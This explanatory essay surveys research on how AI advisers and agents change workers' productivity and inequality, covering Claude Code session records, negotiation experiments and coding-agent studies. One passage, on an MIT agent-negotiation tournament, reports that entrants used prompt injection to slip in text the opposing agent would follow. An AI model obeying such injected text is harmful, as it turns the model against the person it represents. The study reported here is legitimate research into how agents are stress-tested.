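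| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Anthropic concludes that users get most of the benefit from a working grasp of the field and only a little more from deep specialization. Intermediate users reach verified success nearly twice as often as novices, while experts reach it at most about 1.2 times as often as intermediate users.

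Experts also seemed to get far more from each instruction. In a typical expert session, one instruction led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words in a novice session. But much of this gap reflects the work that experts bring. Once Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times without the controls.

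Training as a programmer mattered little. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of that of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers.

### What the expertise rating captures

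Anthropic interprets these results as a reward for domain expertise, but Claude inferred that expertise from how people directed the agent. Giving precise directions, asking for the right checks and correcting mistakes are also signs of skill at directing agents. A person with average accounting knowledge who briefs agents well might therefore receive a high rating, while an excellent accountant who types careless one-line requests might receive a low one. The two abilities are hard to separate in practice, since nobody can state the reconciliation rules without knowing them. The study cannot show how much of the novices' disadvantage comes from ignorance of the field and how much from poor direction.

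The rating also overlaps with the measure of success. If two users receive identical, correct scripts but only one asks the agent to test the script, that request can raise the user's rating, and the passing test lets the success count as verified. The gap in verified success therefore probably overstates the difference in results. Some gap remains on the looser measure, which doesn't require evidence that the work succeeded. Novices failed outright in 23% of sessions, compared with 8–9% for users rated intermediate or higher.

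Claude was the judge in both cases, and the checks on its judgment are limited. When Claude labelled a session as creating or changing code, automatic records showed code changes more than 90% of the time. For its classifications overall, Anthropic reports agreement with a stronger model on "the majority of sessions", which is a low bar, and it considers the sessions too long and complex for human labels to be a definitive check. Anthropic doesn't know whether customers kept what the agent produced. It also suggests that managers may have scored well partly because they tend to confirm when they get what they asked for, and that confirmation counts as evidence of success. Anthropic also sells the product, and outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis because the company owns the transcripts.

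These records also make it hard to find a general skill, because they contain fewer than two sessions per person on average and the study compares sessions, not people. To find out whether directing agents is a skill in its own right, researchers would need to see whether people who do it well on one task also do it well on others. The study also excludes sessions that other programs start automatically, which are a substantial share of activity, so it offers little evidence about dividing work among many agents at once.

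### How much comes from practice

If the skill came mainly from practice, long-standing users should do better than new ones. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) tested this with a sample of Claude use from one week in February 2026, including both chats and coding. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, and again used Claude to judge whether a conversation had succeeded.

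The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, partly because of the tasks they chose. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, the difference fell to about 3 points. It rose to 4 when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the purpose and the user's country.

These people may have learned how to get what they want from the model. They may also have been different from the start, because early adopters of a new technology tend to be more technical. Or the less successful users may have left. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half of them succeed in 70% of their conversations while the other half succeed in 50%, for an average of 60%. If 25 people from the weaker half give up within six months, the 75 who remain average about 63%, although nobody has improved. That rise of about three points is as large as the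 gap Anthropic found within tasks.

Anthropic accepts that its controls rule out only simple versions of these alternatives, such as users choosing easier tasks. A single week's sample, like the early surveys of computer use at work, cannot separate the effect of using the tool from differences between the people who use it. To measure learning properly, Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first week or train a random half of them.

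Even if learning explains all 4 points, the effect is modest. It could be larger in the first weeks, though, because the comparison group includes people who had already used Claude for up to six months. Longer-standing users were also more likely to go back and forth with the model and less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction, contrary to Anthropic's guess a year earlier that sophisticated users would automate more.

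### Leading people and leading AI

Managers scored high in the Claude Code records, so directing agents may be ordinary management applied to a new kind of subordinate. In the best test so far, *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had the same people lead both human and AI teams. They wanted to find out whether AI could stand in for people in a leadership test, but their results also provide evidence on whether leading people and leading AI take the same skill.

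Each of 249 leaders led six teams of three people and six teams of three AI followers running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half led the human teams first. Every team had to solve a puzzle, such as identifying a rare fish and the virus infecting it. The clues were spread among the members, and some were irrelevant. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to question them, manage the time and divide 100 points among five possible answers according to how likely each was. The puzzles required no outside knowledge, so domain expertise could not help.

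Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with AI, with a correlation of 0.67 between their two sets of scores. Six puzzles measure ability imprecisely, so Weidmann and colleagues corrected for that noise and estimated a correlation of 0.81. Some of this correlation comes from skills unrelated to leading, such as typing quickly or solving similar puzzles alone. After they controlled for those skills and for fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), the corrected correlation was 0.69.

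Based on the squared correlation, scores for leading people and leading AI share about two-thirds of their variation, or about half after controlling for the other skills. The rest could reflect a separate skill with AI or the particular way GPT-4o behaved.

Averaged over AI and human teams, a leader one standard deviation above the mean (better than about five in six leaders) solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for a leader one standard deviation below it. In one example, where the clues made two of the five answers equally likely and ruled out the rest, a typical weak leader gave one of the two correct answers 28 points and each of the other four options 18, which is close to guessing. Who led the team explained 57% of the variation in scores among AI teams and 50% among human teams.

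The most successful leaders scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, reading emotions in faces and assigning workers to tasks. Their age, gender, ethnicity and education made no difference. They asked more questions and had more back-and-forth exchanges, but did not write more words. Expressing positive emotion was the only habit whose link to results clearly differed between human and AI teams. It went with better results from people but had no reliable link to the results of AI teams.

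These followers held clues and answered questions, so they were closer to chat assistants than to the agents that reconcile accounts or write software. Leaders did not have to split up a long job, find a hidden error in finished work or repair the damage. The experiment shows that drawing information out of AI takes much the same ability as drawing it out of people, and that this ability varies widely, but it does not cover most of what an agent operator does. Weidmann and colleagues also did not check whether their leaders did well in real jobs. If later work shows that the test predicts job performance, employers could find good operators cheaply, since the AI version cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human one.

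Anthropic's workplace provides some evidence on the parts that the experiment left out. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything the agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week. In response, employees monitor the agents and have built tools to see what they are doing. Managers are already used to choosing what to check when there is too much to read.

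Hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly stress autonomy and judgment relative to technical domain expertise and implementation. By expertise they probably mean the specialised technical knowledge that agents can now supply. Their view therefore probably doesn't conflict with the company's finding that domain expertise makes people better at using Claude Code, because an expert in that study is someone who understands the problem, including an accountant who cannot program. The managers' preferences are only opinions about what makes a good employee, and they come from a company that sells agents and uses them more than almost any other.

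### Machine fluency or a better model

Instructions matter more when an agent acts alone, because the person cannot step in later. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra studied this in an experimental market. Participants wrote instructions for an agent that would bargain over a used 2020 Toyota Camry with other participants' agents. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

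Each participant wrote instructions for both a selling agent and a buying agent, and earned a bonus equal to a thousandth of the average gain. For example, a person whose agents sold at $21,000 and bought at $20,000 would have gained $3,000 and $2,000, and received a bonus of $2.50. Participants could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting final instructions. Everyone had the same goal, so differences in taste should not have affected the results.

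When AI agents negotiated for people, the outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, where the most common result was an even split. If the agents had been impartial optimizers, people's results would have differed only by chance. According to Bronevetsky's notes on the talk *Agentic Interactions* (2026), differences between the people who wrote the instructions accounted for 73% of the variation. Measured characteristics, such as demographics and negotiating experience, accounted for 17%, and the text of the instructions for 63%. These shares overlap because people's characteristics affect what they write.

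Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to instruct an agent so that it effectively pursues one's own goal, and they regard it as a possible new source of inequality. The gap between men's and women's bargaining results reversed when agents bargained for them, which supports the idea that machine fluency differs from skill at the task itself. Someone who bargains well in person may therefore write poor instructions for an agent.

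Still, the experiment covered only one kind of negotiation. It shows that the wording of instructions matters a great deal, but not that people who wrote good ones would also direct agents well in bookkeeping or software. Most of the gains also came at the other party's expense. If better instructions raise the price from $20,000 to $21,000, the seller gains $1,000 that the buyer loses. A skill like this can make incomes more unequal without adding to output, except when it prevents a deal from falling through.

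Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) produced almost the opposite result. Sixty-nine employees in its San Francisco office each got $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded the employees' belongings with no human involvement. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

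People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are considerable given the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38 and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

Instructions seemed to matter much less. Some participants told their agents to negotiate in a friendly way and others told them to bargain hard. Goods from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and the remaining $1 or so could easily have been chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

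Anthropic notes that this is in tension with the findings of Imas and colleagues. Much of the tension may come from what varied in each experiment. Suppose good instructions can add $400 to the price of a car and a better model can add another $400. If everyone uses the same model and writes their own instructions, the differences in price will come from the instructions. If the models differ widely and one interviewer collects everyone's wishes in the same way, most of the differences will come from the models. In Project Deal, participants did not draft and test a strategy for money. Anthropic classified their instructions only by whether they were aggressive, which is more a matter of style than skill. With 69 participants, it could also have missed a moderate effect.

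That cannot be the whole explanation, because Imas also reports that switching to better models made little difference in the car negotiations. The task may matter as well. A weaker model can bargain over a single price between two known limits if its instructions are good. The agents in Project Deal also had to find trading partners among more than 500 listed items and decide what was worth pursuing.

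Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel, in which employees in six offices sent agents to exchange books. Anthropic replayed each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. But the researchers chose the instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how much ordinary users differ. The market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A person who could describe their tastes more fully would presumably have done better, whichever model they had.

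Vaccaro, Curhan and colleagues ran an international competition at MIT in which entrants wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated against one another in a round-robin tournament. Techniques specific to AI worked well, including prompt injection, which means slipping in text that the other side's model follows as an instruction. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that agents combining such techniques with established principles of human negotiation could do far better than agents relying on either alone. So machine fluency may be partly domain expertise, here in negotiation, and partly knowledge of how the models behave. The knowledge of models may be less durable, because model makers try to block tricks such as prompt injection.

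### How unequal the skill is

The size of the gap differs greatly between the studies. In the puzzle experiment, strong leaders solved five times the share of problems that weak leaders did, but the task gave leaders a great deal of influence, because followers could talk only to the leader, who alone made the final decision. In the Claude Code records, which come from ordinary work, the gap was about twofold between novices and intermediate users and small above that. If the Claude Code pattern holds in other jobs, most people could get most of the benefit by learning enough about their field to say what they want and recognize a wrong answer. That would favour the second camp's prediction of narrower gaps more than the first camp's prediction of large rewards at the top.

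In the first camp's leading model, though, experts earn their income from the problems that agents fail to solve. The closest equivalent in the records is a session that ran into trouble. Intermediate and expert users both rescued at least part of the work in 80–81% of such sessions, which suggests that expertise beyond the intermediate level adds little even there. But experts ran into trouble less often, and the estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom to the top of the expertise scale, so the experts' troubled sessions may have involved harder problems. If so, equal recovery rates would mean that experts were better at recovering.

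People may also fail to notice gaps in how well agents serve them. Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, with 4 as perfectly balanced. Deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06 and those made by Opus agents 4.05, even though Haiku's users did worse. Customers who can't tell that an agent has served them badly have little reason to pay extra for a person who could direct it better, or to improve their own instructions.

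These studies all measured how well people did on each task, not how many tasks one person could oversee, which could matter more. If an expert reaches verified success in 33 of every 100 sessions and an intermediate user in 28, the expert succeeds about 1.2 times as often. If the expert can also supervise twice as many sessions a day, checking them just as carefully, the expert gets about 2.4 times as many successes. The tenfold spread in computing use among OpenAI's researchers suggests that people differ in how many agents they run, but it doesn't show whether the heaviest users could check everything their agents produced.

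## Who gains when AI advises workers

Most experiments with AI at work have tested it as an adviser rather than an agent. The AI drafts a reply or suggests a diagnosis, and a person decides whether to use it. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts that this kind of AI helps the least knowledgeable workers most and may leave the best experts worse off. Experiments can test the part of that prediction about output.

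The early results mostly agreed with it. In 2023 Noy and Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks such as press releases. Those who could use ChatGPT worked faster and wrote better, and the weakest writers gained most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 management consultants in the same year. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, gives the rise in quality as about 43% for the initially weaker consultants and 17% for the top half. But on work beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who had it did 19 percentage points worse than those who did not, according to Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

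### How an AI passed on good workers' habits

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known workplace study, followed 5,172 support workers at a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses, in chats of about 40 minutes each. The AI suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the workers saw the suggestions, and they could send, edit or ignore them.

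The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, about two years before ChatGPT came out. The tool offered no suggestions on problems for which it had too little training data.

The company could train only a few workers at a time, so people on the same team got the AI on different dates. Workers who got it went from resolving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5. Some of that rise would have come anyway as people gained experience, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each worker with others who did not have the tool at the time, and adjusted for time in the job. They estimated the gain from the AI at 15%.

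Less skilled and less experienced workers became about 30% more productive. The best and most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their service fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and AI did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI spread the habits of the best workers. Its makers trained it on past chats, labelled by how they turned out and by whether the company rated the worker a top performer. It could therefore pick up habits that nobody had written down, such as asking more questions before diagnosing the problem. After the AI was introduced, less skilled workers' messages became more like those of their more skilled colleagues.

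The strongest evidence that workers learned from the AI comes from software outages, when its suggestions disappeared. Workers still resolved problems faster than they had before they had the AI, especially those who had used it longest and followed it most closely. However, workers chose how closely to follow the advice, and those who followed it most closely may also have been the keenest to learn.

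The best workers supplied the examples the AI learned from but gained little from using it. They also began to follow its suggestions more closely, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions may have fewer original solutions to learn from as a result. Economists who expect firms and owners to gain most would point out that the skill of a few employees had become part of a product an AI company could sell.

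### When advice made the best workers worse

A later experiment suggests that AI advice can lower the quality of the best workers' service more than slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 support workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, over four weeks in early 2024. All had been in the job for less than a year. Alibaba gave about half of them, chosen at random, an AI that suggested a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a solution. Chats lasted about eight minutes, and workers often handled two or three at once.

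Access to the AI cut the time workers took to identify a problem by about 8% and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. More than a third of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the AI did not change that share. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba kept the same rules on what workers could offer, so the AI could improve the conversation but not the remedy customers received.

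They then sorted the workers into fifths by their earlier ratings. The AI raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth and lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth, where slightly more customers also had to come back. Among workers with the AI, the gap between the top and bottom fifths shrank from 1.8 points to 0.9.

Part of this narrowing may be due to chance. Ni and colleagues sorted workers using only about 33 ratings each, collected over four weeks, so a run of angry customers could put an ordinary worker in the bottom fifth. That worker's ratings would probably recover without any help. A comparison with equally low-rated workers who had no AI should remove this effect. But the estimated gain for the bottom fifth is about as large as the raw 0.80-point rise in their ratings, which implies that low-rated workers without AI hardly recovered at all. That would be surprising, so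 the true gain is probably smaller. Ni and colleagues report similar results when they sort workers by other measures, such as speed, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing.

With the AI, top workers also did worse on measures that weren't used to sort them. They replied about 9% more slowly over the whole chat, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. They also seem to have spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, though the evidence is statistically weak. Ni and colleagues suggest that the AI led these workers to switch between customers more, so the customer they had left waited longer. They found no sign that top workers received worse suggestions or relied on them too much. The top fifth used the suggestions in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth.

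### Advice and the education gap

Studies inside one company usually compare workers with similar schooling, because companies hire people who can do the job. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports an experiment run outside firms, with 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had a high-school diploma and had completed less than half of any further course, while the better-educated group had completed more than half of one.

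Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. The email came with a report containing text, a chart and a table. Participants had to reply with answers to three questions about the problem and a proposed solution. About half of them, chosen at random, could consult an assistant running on GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in 2025. Another AI model graded the replies, two-thirds for content and one-third for writing. Its grades closely matched those of two economics students who marked a sample.

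Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person in it would outscore about 71% of the less educated group. The assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and the better-educated group's by 0.83, which narrowed the gap to 0.14, a quarter of its original size. Less educated people with AI scored much higher than better-educated people without it.

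The scoring scale may hide some of the remaining gap, because people with full marks cannot show that they could have done better. With AI, 21% of the better-educated participants scored at or near the maximum, compared with 13% of the less educated.

Immediately afterwards, everyone answered further questions about the same problem without AI. The better-educated group led by 0.30 standard deviations among people who had not had the assistant and by 0.20 among those who had, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The assistant had done far more to equalize the replies people handed in than their understanding of the problem. But Cruces and colleagues found no sign that using it had harmed anyone's understanding, and the less educated group did slightly better for having had it.

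These questions came minutes after the task, so the answers are weak evidence of lasting skill. Imas describes a less encouraging experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. Engineers who handed the whole job to the AI tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations scored 65% or more. The support workers who kept some of their gains during outages had done the same job for months, which may have given them more chances to learn.

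### Experiments in which the stronger pulled ahead

Unlike support workers, who receive problems from customers, business owners have to decide what to ask about and what to do with the answer. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs with businesses ranging from poultry farms to fast-food restaurants. One group got a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp, and the other got a standard business guide.

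On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But among owners whose businesses had been performing below the median, performance fell by the equivalent of nearly 10% of revenue or profit. Among the other owners, it rose by about 15%, although the evidence for this gain is weaker. If an owner in the first group earned $100 a month and one in the second earned $200, those changes would leave them with $90 and $230, raising the ratio between their earnings from 2 to about 2.6.

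The stronger students also gained more in a study of a university debating competition in Spain, which Agrawal and colleagues cite. In *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) had 142 students debate one on one in spring 2023, on questions such as rent control. After a first round without AI, about half the students, chosen at random, received 20 minutes' training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare. Expert judges who did not know about the experiment scored recordings of the debates.

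Among students who had scored in the top half in the first round, those with ChatGPT later scored 5% higher than those without it. In the bottom half, ChatGPT made no difference. Students on merit scholarships also gained far more from ChatGPT than the rest. The experiment was small, and more than half of the students had never used ChatGPT before, so the weaker ones might have done better with more practice.

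A milder version of the same result appeared in investment analysis, where AI summaries helped both sophisticated and unsophisticated investors but widened the gap between them. Alex Kim and four colleagues (2024) tested whether AI summaries of companies' earnings calls help people forecast the next year's earnings. LeCompte, in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, reports that summaries matched to the reader's level improved accuracy by 18% for sophisticated investors and 7% for unsophisticated ones, compared with reading the raw transcripts.

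### What stronger participants did with the advice

Otis and colleagues at first thought that the weaker Kenyan owners did badly because they asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

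Every owner received both generic suggestions and ideas suited to their business. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the weaker owners were more likely to follow the generic suggestions, cutting prices and spending more on advertising. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their businesses. A cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

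Cutting prices is risky for a business with thin margins. Suppose a car wash charges $5 and each wash costs $4 to provide. A 10% price cut halves the profit on each wash, from $1 to 50 cents, so the owner needs twice as many customers to earn the same.

The records from Argentina also suggest that the two education groups differed more in how they used the assistant than in how much they used it. Both groups sent it about three messages and asked for help with a similar share of the task. The better-educated participants more often told it how to reason through the problem and what the reply should contain. They were also about 10 percentage points less likely to copy its text whole into their answers. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, these differences do not prove that better instructions caused the better replies.

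In the investment study, the summaries were already matched to the reader, so skill at writing prompts probably explains little of the gap. Roldán-Monés thinks the stronger debaters were better both at getting information out of ChatGPT and at using it, but the judges' scores do not show how much each contributed. These studies suggest that much of the stronger participants' advantage came from judging the advice, which takes knowledge of the field. Agrawal and colleagues would call this skill payoff judgment.

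Judgment matters less when a person can use the AI's answer unchanged. Roldán-Monés argues that this is why weaker workers gain most in writing tasks. Support workers at Alibaba could send a suggestion with one click, and 64% of the Argentine participants who used the assistant copied its text in full. Debaters, by contrast, have to respond to an opponent, and business owners have to put the advice into practice.

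del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, found a similar pattern when they reviewed the experiments. Novices tended to benefit most on simple tasks, which have clear goals and need little background knowledge. On complex tasks, the evidence was mixed. Renda, in *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, likewise describes an experiment with 1,053 students in which ChatGPT brought novices closer to experts on well-defined tasks.

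del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that gains on simple tasks may come from "passive pasting", in which people submit the AI's text unchanged. This matters for pay, because a worker who adds nothing to the AI's answer has raised their output without gaining a skill that employers need to pay for. The employer could eventually use the AI's answer without the worker.

The type of task does not fully explain who gains. Taobao's chats were short and followed standard procedures, yet the best workers' service got worse with AI, apparently because it disrupted the way they worked. Benzell and Myers (2026) model why the experiments disagree. In their model, inequality can rise or fall as AI improves.

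### What single-task experiments leave out

These experiments used old models. The newest was GPT-4.1, which Cruces and colleagues used in autumn 2025. Ni and colleagues published their paper in 2026, but Alibaba ran the test in early 2024. Newer models might give struggling business owners advice that needs less sifting, especially if the models could see the firm's accounts. That would help the weaker owners most. Newer models might also make the person's contribution unnecessary in more jobs. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

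Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify over 70% of the experimental studies as tests of simple, well-defined tasks. In most professional jobs, goals are less clear and one task depends on another.

A more basic limit is that everyone in such an experiment does the same task. Lichtinger points out that in a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos while a partner manages clients and decides strategy. If both wrote a memo in an experiment, AI might help the associate more, but the result would not show that AI could take over the associate's memos and not the partner's work.

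The same problem arises between occupations. An experiment on accountants alone might find that AI narrows the gap between juniors and seniors, but it could not detect a widening gap between accountants and cleaners.

Experiments inside firms also leave out people the firm did not hire. AI could spread expertise and let some of them do the job, as some economists predict. The Argentine results give this some support, because less educated people with AI outscored better-educated people without it. But nobody in the experiment was applying for a job, and the task needed no specialist knowledge.

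Measuring an AI tool's effect on a worker also assumes that the worker keeps the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that firms might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them, or by developing AI that replaces them. Their data do not include wages, total demand for labour or the skills of new recruits, so the researchers cannot tell which happened.

Access and training are more equal in experiments than outside them. Imas cites a survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. Suppose AI raises a weak worker's output by 30% and a strong worker's by 10%, but only 25% of weak workers use it, compared with 90% of strong workers. Average output then rises by 7.5% among weak workers and 9% among strong ones, so the gap widens even though AI helps each weak user more. When Alibaba gave the same tool to workers in the same job, the weakest used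 it most, so unequal use outside experiments may depend on which jobs and firms offer AI.

Most of these studies measure output, not pay. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical support worker's pay, and workers earned them by hitting targets such as chats handled per hour. Faster novices might therefore have earned more, unless the company raised the targets.

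Cruces and colleagues paid for performance but ranked each participant only against people with the same education and the same access to AI. The top third of each group received about $18, the middle third half as much and the bottom third nothing. Average pay was therefore the same for both education groups, with or without AI, although the assistant had closed three-quarters of the gap in their scores. The Kenyan study comes closest to measuring income, because small business owners generally live on their profits, and the gap widened in that study.

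## Who gains when agents carry out the work

Ide and Talamàs predict that once AI can do a job instead of only advising on it, the largest gains go to the most knowledgeable people. Most of the evidence comes from software development, because the websites where programmers share code record each step of the work.

Programmers save related edits together as a "commit". When the work is ready, they open a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared code. The team periodically packages the code as a "release" that users can install. An agent can speed up commits without speeding up releases.

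### Experienced developers and Cursor's agent

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, added an agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. The economist Suproteem Sarkar studied what changed in *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026). Schulz describes the study in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, published on Cursor's own website. Companies that had used Cursor before the agent came out went on to merge 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend at companies that did not use Cursor.

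According to an outside summary, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the study compared 24 organizations that chose Cursor early with 8 others. If merges at the eight grew by 10% for reasons unrelated to AI, merges at the 24 would have had to grow by 53% to produce Sarkar's estimate, because 1.53 is 39% more than 1.10. The comparison removes changes that affected the whole industry, but not anything peculiar to companies that chose Cursor early, such as faster hiring. With only eight companies for comparison, one unusual case could also move the result.

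The extra merges seem to have been real work. The average pull request did not shrink, so companies were not just cutting the same work into smaller pieces. Teams also did not reverse significantly more of their merged changes over the next six months.

The 39% is an average for whole companies, so it doesn't show who gained. To compare people, Sarkar looked at how often 86,665 developers accepted the agent's edits. An extra 6.6 years of experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate, for example 53 edits in 100 instead of 50. With Cursor's autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, less experienced developers accepted more. A general preference for AI code among experienced developers therefore doesn't explain the agent result, and the reversal is in the direction that Ide and Talamàs predict.

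But developers who accept more code are not necessarily more productive. Schulz offers three explanations for the pattern: experienced developers may direct agents better, judge the code more confidently, or give the agent better-defined tasks. Only the first is clearly skill at directing agents. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership also reports that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. This probably doesn't mean that designers direct coding agents better, since their requests may be simpler or they may miss faults that an engineer would catch.

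Planning is better evidence of skill, because developers who planned before asking for code accepted more of it. Here too the difference is small, as developers with 6.6 more years of experience were only 1.6 percentage points more likely to send the agent a planning message first.

### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which arrived in 2022; agents that edit files and run programs while the developer watches, which arrived in early 2025; and agents that take a task, work alone and return a finished pull request, which arrived later that year.

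Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similar developer who never adopted the tool, using the non-adopter's activity from exactly a year earlier. Same-year activity would have been a poor comparison because many non-adopters were probably using AI without leaving a trace.

People may also take up a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate the tool's measured effect. To gauge this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software to run the same way on any computer, was associated with a lasting rise of about 23%. Even if busy periods inflated the AI results by that much, agents that work alongside the developer would still have raised commits by more than 80%.

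The table shows how much each kind of tool added to a developer's previous output, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

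The columns add up to about 180% more commits but only about 30% more releases for a developer who uses all three. Agents write wordier code than people do, which probably explains some of the large rise in lines of code, but not why the gain keeps shrinking between commits and releases. Claude Code users released 29% more, while the estimated gains for GitHub's and OpenAI's agents were close to zero, though this may be because the tools attract different developers.

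Users have not taken up the extra software. Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store between 2023 and early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings at that point grew from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether people have no more attention to give. Either way, a developer who uses agents to publish twice as many apps may not earn any more.

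### Why human review limits the gains

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, such as reviewing or deciding what to include. How much the gains shrink depends on the elasticity of substitution between that output and the new effort. If it were well above 1, extra code could largely compensate for a lack of reviewers. At 0, the two would have to be combined in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for each frame. They estimate it at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

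If the previous stage produces A times as much as before and people put in the same effort, the model multiplies the next stage's output by

(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity of 0.25, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. The previous stage's output has a weight of 0.75 and human effort has a weight of 0.25, which happens to equal the elasticity.

Suppose the same numbers applied to accounting, with agents drafting reconciliations and an accountant checking them. If the agents drafted twice as many, the accountant would complete 43% more reconciliations. If they drafted ten times as many, the accountant would complete 59% more, and further drafts would add almost nothing. The model has five such steps between a line of code and a software release, and by the same formula an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

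The people who check and decide become more valuable as a result, which is the effect the first camp relies on. Before the agents arrived, 1% more checking time would have raised completed reconciliations by 0.25%. Once the number of drafts has doubled, 1% more checking time raises them by 0.73%, and an extra hour of checking adds about four times as much output as before.

The 0.25 estimate is less certain than the pattern it summarizes. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from autocomplete alone, because that tool affects only the writing of code, and they describe the exercise as suggestive. When they applied the result to agents that work alongside developers, it underpredicted the gains in files, commits and pull requests by roughly two-thirds. Those agents also help with the stages after writing code. Agents that work alone go further, and raised pull requests by twice as much as commits.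 The bottleneck is therefore moving from writing code to reviewing it, releasing it and finding users.

The formula also assumes that people spend as much time on each stage as before. Developers who write less code by hand can spend the time they save on review, which would let more of the agents' work pass through that stage.

### When checking costs more than the agent saves

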